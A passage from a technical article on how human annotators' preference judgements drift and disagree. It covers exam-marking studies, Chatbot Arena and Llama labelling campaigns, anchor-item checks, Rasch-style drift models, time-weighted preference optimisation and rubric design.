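With R at 0.68, as in the three-day test, and a hypothetical agreement rate of 0.63, s is 0.31/0.36, or about 0.86. Instability alone would make annotators disagree on 32% of pairs, and real differences in preference alone would make them disagree on 14%. Together they produce 37% disagreement, less than the sum of 46%, because a slip sometimes makes two people with opposite preferences agree.

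| R | s when A = 0.63 | s when A = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 0.86 | Impossible (above 1) |
| 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The agreement rate here is hypothetical because each participant in the three-day test judged answers to their own queries, so no two people judged the same pairs. The estimate of R is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.57 to 0.78, which allows s to be anywhere from 0.73 to 1. Memory would also bias the result. If participants had remembered and repeated their choices on a tenth of the pairs, the real R would be about 0.64 and s about 0.95.

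The formula assumes that annotators choose between two options, that their slips are independent, and that their preferences don't change between the two occasions. It also requires A and R to come from the same people and similar pairs. Non-attitudes violate the assumption that a stable preference exists. If annotators choose at random on every pair, R is 0.5, the denominator is zero and s is undefined.

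Unequal care among annotators can look like a difference in preferences. Suppose everyone has the same preferences, but half the annotators always express them and the other half choose at random. Average consistency is 0.75 and average agreement is 0.625, so the formula gives s as 0.75 when it is really 1. The developer can correct for this by using each annotator's own consistency:

2s − 1 = (2A − 1) / √((2R₁ − 1) × (2R₂ − 1))

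This has the same form as the normalised cross-kappa that Wong and colleagues used to compare groups in different cities, but it compares two people instead of two groups. It needs many repeats from each person, because 20 would leave R₁ and R₂ too uncertain to be useful.

A developer could infer from a low s that more careful work won't remove most of the disagreement, but not whether the annotators want different things or just read the rubric differently.

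## Records of how judgements change over weeks and years

Splitting disagreement into slips and real differences only works if annotators' preferences stay the same between the two judgements, and preferences may change over a campaign of several months. If a whole team gradually starts to favour shorter answers, its members can still agree with each other, and a repeat test after three days will barely detect the change. Exam boards have the longest records of such changes, because they mark thousands of scripts to what should be one standard and do so for the same exam every year.

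### Exam marking

Much of the research on examiners uses the many-facet Rasch model, which separates an examiner's severity from the quality of the work. If P(k) is the probability that a candidate receives score k, then

ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = ability − task difficulty − examiner severity − step(k)

where step(k) is how hard it is to get from score k − 1 to score k. Making an examiner one unit harsher has the same effect as making every candidate one unit weaker. Analysts can estimate severity separately for each marking session and watch whether it moves.

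In *All types of experience are equal, but some are more equal*, Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou used this model on speaking tests in Finnish as a second language. Their data cover 104 examiners, 45 marking sessions and 59,899 candidates from 2009 to 2019. Examiners became slightly more lenient as they gained experience, and how much depended on the type of experience. Those who skipped sessions were more likely to mark inconsistently. The researchers link this to losing touch with the other examiners, although people who skip sessions may differ in other ways.

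Drift can also bring examiners closer together. *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (Hoskens and Wilson, 2001) estimated examiners' severity in five successive periods as they marked an essay from California's Golden State Examination. The examiners drifted towards the mean. Measurement error explains some of this movement, since an examiner who looks extreme in one period will usually look less so in the next. But error alone would not narrow the overall spread, so a shrinking spread is better evidence that examiners really converged. To test whether feedback reduced drift, Hoskens and Wilson also gave it to team leaders, who passed it on to their examiners. The comparison with a control condition failed, apparently because of contamination among the team leaders.

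Examiners' marking can change in ways other than severity. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, followed the marking of the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American school students take for university credit. Some examiners' accuracy changed significantly as the marking progressed, while others changed how they used the score scale. An examiner who starts to avoid the highest and lowest marks, a habit known as central tendency, may be no harsher on average but will separate good essays from bad ones less clearly. *Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) analysed central tendency alongside drift in severity and examiners' experience.

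A group of raters can be more stable over time than its individual members. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) covers the writing paper of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014. Individual examiners' severity and consistency were unstable, so one year's figures predicted the next year's poorly. The group's characteristics became more stable when its members stayed, and less predictable when few returned and many newcomers joined.

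The most reassuring result comes from Measurement Incorporated, a company that marks exams. Its *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarises research by three of its staff on a test that several American states used from 2016 to 2018. They compared examiners' marks with experts' marks on benchmark answers. Mathematics marking was fairly stable, and short answers in English received slightly harsher marks over time. Essay marking became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. Altogether, the drift changed students' scores by less than one point on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points, which is under a quarter of one per cent. But a student's score combines many answers, so larger changes in how examiners marked particular traits could have offset each other.

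### Tweets and images

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) documents a text-labelling campaign in unusual detail. Three students, all native Setswana speakers, labelled tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After practising on 65 tweets, they labelled seven batches of 500 between mid-March and late May.

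The researchers used Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels, or 0.2 here. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, which means the agreement rate fell from about 94% to 68%. More than half of the decline came between Batch 4, when kappa was 0.82, and Batch 5, when it was 0.64.

Kappa for all the tweets together was 0.76, which counts as "excellent" on the scale the researchers cite. Because this kappa fixes chance agreement at 0.2, the pooled value is the average of the batch values, weighted by size. Four better batches raised that average, so the pooled figure does not show that about 42% of the tweets came from three batches with values of only 0.60 to 0.64. The choice of coefficient also raised the result, since the students hardly used two of the five labels and real chance agreement was therefore higher than 0.2. Fleiss'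 kappa, which takes the label shares into account, would be about 0.70 for the whole dataset.

The students did not always label a tweet at the same time, and agreement was much higher when they did.

| Time between the first and last label on a tweet | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

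Abdulmumin and colleagues call this time gap the strongest predictor of agreement and recommend that annotators finish each batch within a set window. They expect that better scheduling would produce much higher agreement on the same tweets, but they did not test this. The gap grew along with almost everything else that changed during the campaign. It averaged less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the last, and the later batches coincided with coursework deadlines and preparation for the end of the semester. Students who were tired or distracted by their studies might have spread out their work and judged less carefully. A fairer test would compare tweets with short and long gaps within the same batch.

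The pattern in the table is also odd if time itself causes disagreement. Kappa was 0.80 whether the labels were minutes apart or most of a day apart, and the largest difference is between those tweets and the ones that all three students labelled within a minute of each other. There were 901 of these, and the students typically took 9 to 20 seconds per tweet, so they must have moved through the list almost in step. The researchers describe the students as working independently, and none of them could see the others' labels. But 98% agreement is surprisingly high for a task in which, the researchers say, the line between negative and neutral is often ambiguous. If the students sat together and talked, scheduling more work that way would raise agreement without necessarily improving the labels.

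Other explanations for the decline are no more certain. Speed seems an unlikely cause, because the students sped up most between Batches 1 and 2, when agreement held steady. Two of them began to give the same label several times in a row, which the researchers interpret as labelling without paying attention. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the practice batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 near the end. Randomly ordered labels would produce average runs of about 1.6 if they matched the finished dataset's proportions, and 2 if they were split evenly between negative and neutral. A batch with fewer positive tweets could therefore also have lengthened the runs. The researchers conclude that harder tweets did not cause the decline, because agreement hardly varied with a tweet's length or with how clearly software identified its language. Neither measure captures irony,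 which is one reason they give for the confusion between negative and neutral tweets.

Judgements can also change within one session. CIFAR-10H is a dataset in which 2,571 crowdworkers each sorted 200 small images into ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) compares each worker's accuracy on the first and second hundred images. Average accuracy was 94.9%, and 18 workers (0.7%) fell by more than ten percentage points. If every worker had been 94.9% accurate throughout, chance would have produced roughly one drop that large, so most of the 18 probably did get worse. The count leaves out smaller declines and workers who improved, so it doesn't measure how tiring the task was for most people.

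Half of those 18 workers passed the attention checks. One got nine out of ten right, even though their accuracy dropped to about 15% around the hundredth image before recovering. Checks came about once every 20 images, so a lapse of that length might include only one.

A smaller study shows how repeat tests can miss a change between sessions. In the project on the phrase "rather than", Zamaraeva and colleagues found that one annotator called 5.6% of the 2026 uses annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The rate was flat within each batch. The hidden repeats came later in the same batch as the original items, so they could not have revealed a jump between batches. Both annotators were authors of the paper, and they labelled the second batch on a different day, after the first had been analysed. Thinking about the results may have made this annotator quicker to call a use annoying.

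### Severity and weights in a comparison

The same change in severity would do less harm in preference data, because annotators compare two responses instead of marking one. Suppose an annotator privately scores each response as its quality, q, minus the annotator's severity, h. The difference between the scores is

(q(A) − h) − (q(B) − h) = q(A) − q(B)

An annotator who grows harsher towards everything still picks the same response when choosing between responses. Zamaraeva and colleagues make a similar point about their own study. If an annotator becomes more easily annoyed by all kinds of text, the change affects comparisons between the kinds less than it affects the overall rate of annoyance.

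Changes in what annotators care about do not cancel. Suppose the quality of a response depends on its accuracy and detail, with weights w₁ and w₂. Then

d = w₁ × (accuracy of A − accuracy of B) + w₂ × (detail of A − detail of B)

In a hypothetical comparison, response A is ahead by 1 unit on accuracy, and response B is ahead by 1.5 units on detail. At the start of a campaign, annotators give accuracy a weight of 1.5 and detail a weight of 0.5, so A's weighted lead, d, is 0.75, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 68% of annotators choose A. Six months later, both weights are 1, so d is −0.5 and the predicted share falls to 38%. A reward model trained on the later labels would score B above A, the reverse of one trained on the earlier labels.

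Monitoring severity might not reveal this reversal. The weights add up to 2 on both occasions, so annotators' average mark would stay the same if the average scores for accuracy and detail were equal. Most of the exam results concern severity and provide little evidence about weights. Changes in how examiners use the scale are more relevant, because an examiner who keeps accuracy marks near the middle of the scale but uses the full range for style gives style more influence over the total.

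Severity can still affect which pairs reach the reward model. HelpSteer3 discarded a pair if any annotator rejected both responses. If three annotators each independently reject both responses on 5% of pairs, this rule removes 14% of the data. If harsher standards raise the rate to 10%, it removes 27%, probably including many of the hardest prompts. Severity also doesn't cancel out when a developer builds pairs from separate ratings made by different people, or by one person months apart.

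### Preference campaigns

Developers have published very little about drift in preference data. Their papers describe collecting data over weeks or months, but rarely show how annotators would have judged the same pairs at the beginning and at the end.

The longest record comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where unpaid visitors talk to two language models at once and vote for the one they prefer. They can also vote that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) tracks these votes for pairs of models that did not change. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes within the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In a simpler comparison of earlier and later votes on 14 pairs, the share rose for every pair, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

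The rise was slower among pairs that stayed on the site longer. It was 1.54 points a month for those with at least three months of votes and 1.10 points for the few with at least six. Most of the votes came from 2024, and the typical vote was on a pair that visitors judged over only about two months, so the long trend depends on joining many short records.

The trend also describes the site's audience more than individual people. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users by January 2024, or fewer than three votes each on average. Visitors write their own prompts, so the prompts can change even when the models are held fixed. Harder questions or more demanding newcomers could produce the same rise as people losing patience with old models. The measure captures harsher verdicts on both responses, and such a change cancels out when a visitor picks a winner.

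Meta collected its Llama 2 comparisons in weekly batches. Over successive batches, annotators rated more pairs "negligibly better/unsure" and fewer "significantly better". Meta attributes this to improvements in the models that wrote the responses, which made it harder to choose between two good responses. This is plausible, but the same trend would have appeared if annotators had become more reluctant to call anything "significantly better". Distinguishing between these explanations would require anchor items, which are fixed pairs that annotators rate again in later batches.

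Reward-model accuracy can't show whether annotators' standards have changed. Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch as a test set, and its helpfulness reward model predicted 81% of helpfulness choices rated "significantly better" but only 55% of those rated "negligibly better". As close pairs become more common, accuracy falls even if annotators' standards stay the same.

How annotators use the strength scale can strongly affect the next round of training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a process in which Meta collected new preferences in each cycle but trained only on pairs rated "significantly better" or "better". If annotators became more cautious and moved some pairs from "better" to "slightly better", those pairs would drop out of the training data, even though the annotators still chose the same responses. Meta trained its reward models on all the preferences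 available at the time, but used only the latest batches for direct preference optimisation. If annotators' standards changed, the reward model would therefore learn a blend of old and new standards, while direct preference optimisation would mostly reflect the new ones.

Anthropic also kept collecting new comparisons as its models improved, and the workers making those comparisons changed too. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose values and data for their models, reports that the company began with prolific American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and later hired people through the freelance site Upwork. A difference between early and late batches could therefore come from changes in the models, the workers or both.

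Outsiders can seldom study how annotators' judgements change over time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that public preference datasets often have timestamps but do not reliably identify annotators. The datasets also usually lack records of breaks, workload and what annotators had judged earlier. Without reliable annotator identifiers, an analyst can see, for example, that labels changed in March but not whether the same people were still giving them.

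### Why judgements drift

Fatigue is the most familiar explanation, and researchers have measured its likely effects outside preference work. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. They also cite an analysis of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists. Over the working day, the trainees' drafts generally became less similar to the versions that senior staff approved, with a partial recovery around lunchtime. Nobody has published equivalent measurements over the day for annotators choosing between chatbot responses.

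Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that stress could do more than make annotators careless. In their version of the Bradley-Terry model, the scores depend on the annotator's state, s:

P(annotators prefer A) = average over s of 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A|s) − r(B|s))))

Suppose the gap is 2 when annotators are fresh, so that 88% choose A, and zero when they are exhausted, so that they choose at random. If they make half of their judgements in each state, 69% of labels favour A and the best-fitting gap is 0.8. This kind of exhaustion weakens the preference but leaves A ahead. If stress instead makes annotators want emotional reassurance, they might consistently favour the warmer response, and collecting more labels from people under the same strain would not remove that preference. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that workers could carry such strain over from labelling harmful content, but they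 present this as a hypothesis, without supporting measurements.

Experience also changes judgements. The best measurement of this is the small rise in leniency among Finnish examiners, but a uniform rise would cancel when two responses are compared. Learning what to look for can change which response an annotator prefers. A new annotator who can't spot a subtle error in code has to rely on the explanation around it, and may give more weight to correctness after a few months of practice. The later labels would be better, but they would disagree with the early ones. There is no good measurement of the size of this effect in preference campaigns.

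Annotators can also revise their criteria because of what they read. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift. In their qualitative study, people needed criteria to grade a language model's outputs, but grading also helped them work out those criteria. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs they had seen. For example, an annotator might ignore citations until a response supports a false claim with an invented journal article, then start checking every reference and penalising responses that would have won a week earlier. The study did not measure how many labels such changes affect in a large campaign.

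Developers sometimes change the criteria themselves. NVIDIA did so during HelpSteer2, but heavier filtering over the same period obscures the effect of the new wording. Developers can compare labels from before and after a deliberate rubric change because they know its date, but they have no such date when annotators change their own criteria.

Staff turnover can move a team's average without anybody changing their mind. If everyone on a team chooses the more accurate response 80% of the time, and people who choose it 60% of the time replace half of them, the team's rate falls to 70%. Measurements from the English exam between 2002 and 2014 are evidence that newcomers also make a group's standards less stable. Anthropic's move between hiring platforms shows that preference campaigns go through similar changes in staff, but it doesn't show what happened to the labels.

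As models improve, their responses can become closer in quality, which lowers agreement even if annotators' standards have not slipped. If the score gap between two responses narrows from 1.5 to 0.5, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that agreement between two annotators will fall from 70% to 53%, and retraining them would not restore it. The shift towards weak preferences among Meta's annotators is direct evidence that pairs felt closer to them, but it does not establish how much of the change came from the responses.

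The newest possible cause is that annotators ask a chatbot to do the judging. The evidence comes from interviews, so the rate is unknown. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed contractors on OpenAI projects, and one said that people used AI "all the time". The rules forbid it, and two contractors said people had lost their jobs over it. Reviewers look for signs such as repetitive wording and very fast work, but they are not allowed to use AI detectors because an internal document describes them as unreliable. A preference label is only a click, so reviewers have no wording to check unless annotators must also explain their choice.

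Annotators can come to rely on AI gradually. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* relays interviews from *New Scientist*, including one with a worker who started by asking a language model to check her work against the guidelines, then found it easier to run everything through the model. Another worker used AI against the rules before he was promoted to a job catching others who did so. The records would show the same annotators throughout, even though much of the judgement had passed to a machine.

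Cox also interviewed a contractor who had worked for several AI companies and said that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst response. Both practices lower agreement between annotators, but labels from a chatbot can raise it. Suppose annotators agree with each other 63% of the time, and a chatbot agrees with them at the same rate and always gives the same answer for a given pair of responses. If half of the labels came from that chatbot, both labels would come from it in a quarter of comparisons, and the overall agreement rate would rise to 72%.

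## How drift is detected and corrected

Suppose annotators choose the longer response in 50% of pairs in January and 60% in June. They may have come to value detail more. A newer model may have written better long responses. Or the vendor may have hired new annotators who already preferred longer responses. The June labels could look the same in all three cases.

Agreement within each month doesn't reveal drift, because it compares annotators only with their colleagues at the time. Suppose the same team judges the same 100 pairs in January and June, and each annotator has about an 85% chance of choosing the response the team currently favours. On 20 of the pairs, one response is more accurate and the other more detailed, and the team favours the accurate one in January and the detailed one in June.

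| Pairs | Agreement within January | Agreement within June | Agreement between a January label and a June label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 on which the standard stays the same | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 20 on which the standard reverses | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| All 100 | 75% | 75% | 65% |

A change of staff can also hide a real change in the responses. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied human reviews of an AI agent that conducts job interviews. One reviewer scored recordings from March to August, and a stricter one joined in late May. In the batch of 10 August, the stricter reviewer scored 112 of the 260 recordings, typically 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer, which pulled the average down by 0.34. The raw average was only 0.13 higher than in early May, but the increase was 0.48 after the researchers corrected for who did the scoring.

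Zhang and Esposito wanted to measure the agent without the effect of the reviewers. A developer looking for drift can instead measure the annotators, most simply by keeping the responses fixed.

### Judging old items again

Exam boards detect drift through trend scoring, in which examiners re-mark a selection of old answers and the board compares the new marks with the original ones. In preference work, annotators re-judge anchor items without seeing the earlier labels.

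Suppose annotators re-judge the same 200 pairs every month, and the new labels usually match the original ones 90% of the time. The monthly figure will vary by chance, with a standard error of

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 200) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

A month at 88% is therefore unremarkable. A fall to 84% is almost three standard errors, and a result that low would occur by chance in only about one month in 200. This calculation treats the 200 labels as independent, but if only two or three people judge the anchors, one person's bad week can move the figure. The developer should therefore spread the anchors across the team.

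A lower match rate could also mean that annotators have become careless. The direction of the changes helps distinguish the two explanations. At 84%, 32 labels differ from the originals. Careless annotators should switch to the shorter response about as often as to the longer one. If 24 of the switches favour the shorter response and 8 the longer, the split is 2.8 standard errors from even, which suggests a new preference for shorter responses.

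Drift can go unnoticed if annotators remember the anchor pairs and repeat their earlier choices. Suppose those choices matched the original labels 90% of the time, but annotators would now match only 84% on a fresh reading. If they remember two-thirds of the pairs, the measured rate is 88%, and the developer sees nothing unusual. Rotating through three sets of 200 pairs gives annotators longer to forget. The sets may differ in difficulty, so the developer should compare each set with its own earlier results. Anchor pairs also become dated as newer models write different kinds of responses, so the developer should keep adding new pairs while the old ones are still in use.

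Frequent testing produces false alarms. If random variation triggers an alarm in 5% of months, a year of monthly tests has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing ten teams separately would produce about six false alarms a year. Setting the limit at 84% reduces a single team's chance of a false alarm to about 6% a year, but it would usually miss a lasting fall to 88%. Averaging several months makes such a fall easier to detect. The standard error of a six-month average is 0.9 points, so an average of 88% is 2.3 standard errors below normal.

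Zhang and Esposito give a rule for how often to check a deployed agent, which also suits anchors:

best interval = √(2c / (κ × q))

Here c is the cost of a check, q is the variance that drift adds each week, and κ is the loss from acting on an out-of-date estimate. If a check becomes four times as expensive, the best interval doubles. The rule assumes gradual drift, but the agent in the study changed mostly in a few steps. A developer who knows when the rubric or the staff changed should run the anchors then, whatever the schedule.

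### How the choice of anchors can create false drift

If the developer picks anchors by their original labels, the later labels can shift even when labeling standards haven't changed. Donoghue and Sgammato explain how this biases t-statistics and kappa in trend scoring.

Suppose annotators rate 20% of pairs "much better" and 80% "slightly better". On a second judgement with no drift, 40% of the "much better" pairs become "slightly better", and 10% of the "slightly better" pairs become "much better". Each change involves 8% of all pairs, so the two cancel out.

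Suppose the developer picks 100 anchors from each group. On re-judging, 40 pairs move down and 10 move up, so the share rated "much better" falls from 50% to 35%. A standard paired test puts this fall more than four standard errors from zero, although the annotators' standards have not changed. The choice of anchors can also distort kappa. The same annotators would have a kappa of 0.50 on a random sample of pairs, but 0.32 on anchors made up of 160 "much better" pairs and 40 "slightly better" ones.

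In Donoghue and Sgammato's simulations, a paired t-test gave far too many false alarms when the sample had equal numbers of answers from each score category, but it worked well when the sample kept the original proportions. However, a sample with equal numbers includes enough answers with rare scores to diagnose a problem with the rubric. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a large American testing programme, uses a mixture of the two designs partly for this reason.

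Their solution is to compare later judgements with second judgements from the original period. For each original label k, the analyst calculates the difference between the average later judgement and the average second judgement from the original period. The analyst then combines the differences:

E = Σ w(k) × difference(k) / √(Σ w(k)² × s(k)²)

where w(k) is the share of all original labels that were k, and s(k) is the standard error of the difference. In the example, second judgements from the original period would be "much better" for 60% of the first group and 10% of the second. If the later judgements give the same percentages, E is zero. If they fall to 45% and 5%, the weighted change is 0.2 × (−15) + 0.8 × (−5) = −7 points. With 100 judgements in each group on each occasion, E is −2.1, which is fairly good evidence of drift. This method gave false alarms about 2% of the time in the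 simulations, whichever way the researchers selected the answers.

The bias largely disappears when annotators choose between two responses whose sides are randomised, because left and right each make up half the labels. It returns if the developer picks clear cases as anchors. Suppose each annotator is right 84% of the time, and the developer keeps only pairs on which two annotators agreed. A third annotator will match the agreed label about 82% of the time, so an apparent fall from 100% to 82% does not indicate drift. The developer should estimate the anchors' usual match rate from earlier re-judgements, not from the agreement used to select them.

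### Models of changing severity

Anchors show how much judgements have moved, but a statistical model can also use the ordinary work between anchor tests. The many-facet Rasch model used in exam marking can include a different severity for each period:

ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality − criterion difficulty − severity(j, t) − step(k)

Here j is the examiner and t is the period. If the analyst estimates each period separately, an examiner who marks only a few answers in a week will have a very uncertain severity for that week. Uto's 2022 model addresses this by linking each period to the last:

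severity(j, t) = severity(j, t − 1) + a random change with standard deviation σ(j)

The larger an examiner's σ, the more their severity drifts. Suppose an examiner's severity was 0.2 last week, and the estimate from this week's marks alone is 0.8, with a standard error of 0.4. If σ is 0.3 and last week's value is certain, the combined estimate is about 0.42. Linking the periods reduces noise, but it would also understate a sudden change, such as one caused by a new rubric.

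*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) adds two other effects of the order in which examiners judge work. A score can depend on the quality of the work judged just before it, and an examiner can become better or worse at telling good work from bad. An examiner may lose this ability through fatigue without becoming harsher, and a model that tracks only severity would not detect this change.

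An analyst can place new annotators on an existing scale by fixing the scores of items that many people have already judged. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, did this with 70 social media comments, each with more than 200 human annotations for hate speech. They fixed the comment scores and question difficulties at the values estimated from human annotations, then estimated how severely nine language models rated the comments. The same approach would suit a new team of human annotators.

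Sachdeva and Boudol also found that agreement can be high even when a scale works badly. When they fitted a separate scale to the language models' ratings, the answer options for a question about violence were out of order, so a higher option didn't reliably indicate a more hateful comment. Krippendorff's alpha for that question was still 0.76.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) tested the many-facet model on OpenAI's summarisation data in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*. They used 6,312 sets of ratings, in which 15 people scored summaries from 19 sources on four scales from 1 to 7. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback rose above every other source, including the human-written summaries. They conclude that the raw averages were misleading because some models had harsher raters.

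This conclusion is doubtful. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a uniformly harsh rater would have lowered every source's scores by about the same amount. The researchers also fitted the model to each source separately, because a version that included the source as a term had no unique solution. Separate fits may not share a zero point, which could change the ranking. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the work as a proof of concept. Their model has no term for time period, so it corrects for differences between raters but not for drift.

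### A version for preference pairs

Severity cancels when an annotator compares two responses, so a model of drift in preference data needs different terms. An extension of the Bradley-Terry model could include criterion weights that change over time and a bias towards one side of the screen:

ln(P(left) / P(right)) = w₁(t) × (accuracy of left − accuracy of right) + w₂(t) × (detail of left − detail of right) + b(j, t)

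The weights w₁ and w₂ measure how much annotators value accuracy and detail in period t. A positive b means that annotator j favours the left response whatever it contains. As in Uto's model, the analyst could link each period's weights to the previous period's. The analyst could also multiply the first two terms by a separate number for each annotator and period, to allow for changes in the annotator's consistency.

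In the earlier example of changing weights, response A, which was more accurate but less detailed, began with a weighted lead of 0.75. If b is 0.4, an annotator chooses A 76% of the time when it is on the left and 59% when it is on the right. If A were always on the left, an increase in b would look like a stronger preference for A. Randomising the sides removes most of this distortion and lets the analyst estimate b.

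Estimating the weights is harder, because the accuracy and detail scores must mean the same thing in every period. Word counts do, but accuracy scores from the same annotators may drift along with their preferences. Leaving qualities out of the model can also distort the weights. If the more detailed responses in June are also better organised, and the model omits organisation, the weight on detail will include the appeal of good organisation. Estimating the weights from anchor pairs avoids this, because the responses are identical in both months.

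### Why annotators and batches must overlap

These models can't separate differences between annotators from differences between periods unless the annotators' work overlaps. If annotator 1 judges only the January batch and annotator 2 only the June batch, a change in the labels could come from either the annotator or the batch, and more labels of the same kind won't show which.

Zhang and Esposito describe the required overlap as a connected graph. The graph has a dot for each annotator and each batch, and a line joins each annotator to every batch they worked on. It is connected if a path along the lines links every dot to every other. The analyst can compare two annotators directly if they worked on the same batch, and two batches directly if the same annotator worked on both. If annotators 1 and 2 share the January batch and annotators 2 and 3 share the March batch, the analyst can compare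 annotators 1 and 3 through annotator 2.

Each extra link in a chain of comparisons adds error. If a comparison between two people in the same batch has a standard error of 0.1, a chain of four such comparisons, if independent, has a standard error of 0.2. Zhang and Esposito therefore recommend giving part of every batch to two reviewers and keeping at least one reviewer the same across all batches. The developer must also assign items within a batch without regard to difficulty, or an annotator with harder items will wrongly appear harsher.

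A single correction for each annotator may not be enough, because strictness can vary by criterion. In one study, the stricter of two reviewers scored 1.40 standard deviations below the other on how quickly the AI interviewer responded, but only 0.13 below on conversation structure, and yet flagged fewer critical failures. For preference data, this is a reason to estimate separate criterion weights for each annotator if there are enough labels.

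Even with overlap, the correction also assumes that severity stays constant. The gap between the two main reviewers ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across nine shared batches. It varied more than chance would explain but showed no clear trend. Scores from the reviewer who worked throughout also improved, by 0.12 standard deviations a month, compared with 0.10 for the corrected scores of all reviewers.

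Neither check can detect a change that both reviewers share. If both had become 0.1 standard deviations more lenient each month, the corrected scores would have risen just as much even if the agent had not improved. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge this. As outside evidence, they report that support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems, which fits a real improvement but doesn't establish its size. Having the reviewers rescore some March recordings in August would have been a more direct test.

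### Choosing a remedy

Before correcting drift, a developer has to decide whether the annotators' earlier or later standard is better. The old labels need correcting if annotators have since learned to spot false claims, while the new ones need it if annotators have grown tired and started rewarding confident wording.

| Remedy | Main drawback | Evidence from preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain annotators | Leaves existing labels unchanged | No direct test against drift |
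| Re-label old pairs | Uses money that could buy new pairs | No direct test against drift |
| Give old labels less weight | Assumes that the newest standard is best | Language models, simulated drift only |
| Model the period | Needs overlap or anchors | One simple version, simulated drift only |
| Discard old labels | Loses labels that are still valid | Small artificial problem only |

Retraining suits a decline in annotators' work, but its effect needs checking with anchors. The trial of feedback to Californian examiners was inconclusive.

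Re-labelling takes fewer judgements if the anchors show which kinds of pairs the drift has affected. Suppose a developer has 20,000 old pairs, and the standard has changed only for pairs where accuracy conflicts with detail. If a fifth of the pairs have that conflict and the developer can identify them, re-labelling takes 4,000 judgements instead of 20,000.

The most developed tests are of reweighting. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, changed direct preference optimisation so that each label's weight shrinks with age:

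weight = γ^age

With γ at 0.95, a label counts half as much after about 14 periods. In one experiment, the researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 10,000 pairs assigned to 100 artificial time steps. One reward model labelled the pairs before a chosen time step, and another labelled those after it. When the two reward models disagreed on nearly all pairs, the unweighted method mostly learned the old preferences, and weighting improved accuracy by up to 20 percentage points.

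On these data, the two methods performed about equally when the labels changed on 70% of pairs or fewer, and 70% is already a very large shift. Weighting helped in another simulation, where labels moved gradually from American survey answers to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Accuracy was above 60% with weighting and about 55% without it.

Weighting can also waste information if standards have not changed. With γ at 0.95 and equal numbers of labels in each of 100 periods, the weighted labels then carry about as much information as 39% of the full set. Son and colleagues found no loss of accuracy in their test without drift, but the loss might be greater with a smaller dataset. For one set of experiments, they calculated γ from the date of the change, which a developer would seldom know.

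Discarding older data is a more abrupt form of reweighting. Son and colleagues tested it only on an artificial problem with eight parameters, where keeping the most recent third or half of the periods eventually gave about the same accuracy as gradual weighting but took more training steps. In their language-model experiments, they also tried to model the period by adding the time step to each prompt, but this made no meaningful difference.

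OpenAI's summarisation data could support a test with real labels. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) describes 92,842 training and 84,625 validation comparisons, which come from numbered batches and include the source of each summary. An analyst could check whether preferences between the same sources changed from one batch to the next. But the posts differ between batches, so a change would be weaker evidence of drift than a change on anchor pairs.

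## How rubric design changes agreement

Rewriting a rubric can change annotator agreement on the same items by more than 20 percentage points. It can also change what annotators judge, so higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean the labels are closer to what the developer wanted.

### From a vague instruction to a rubric

A developer writing a rubric decides whether annotators give one overall judgement or judge separate criteria, such as accuracy and tone. Annotators can compare two responses or score each one separately. If they compare responses, the developer can allow ties or force a choice, and can ask how much better the preferred response is. The developer may also rank the criteria, add worked examples and require a written reason for each label.

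Suppose a user writes that a pancake recipe for four takes 200 g of flour, 2 eggs and 300 ml of milk, and asks how much to use for six people. Response A gives only the right quantities (300 g, 3 eggs and 450 ml). Response B wrongly gives 400 ml of milk, but also suggests mixing the batter the night before and keeping the finished pancakes warm in the oven. The annotators' only instruction is "choose the more helpful response". If half of them care most about the quantities and half about the tips, two annotators chosen at random will agree about 50% of the time.

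A more usable rubric might read:

1. Write one sentence saying what the user asked for.
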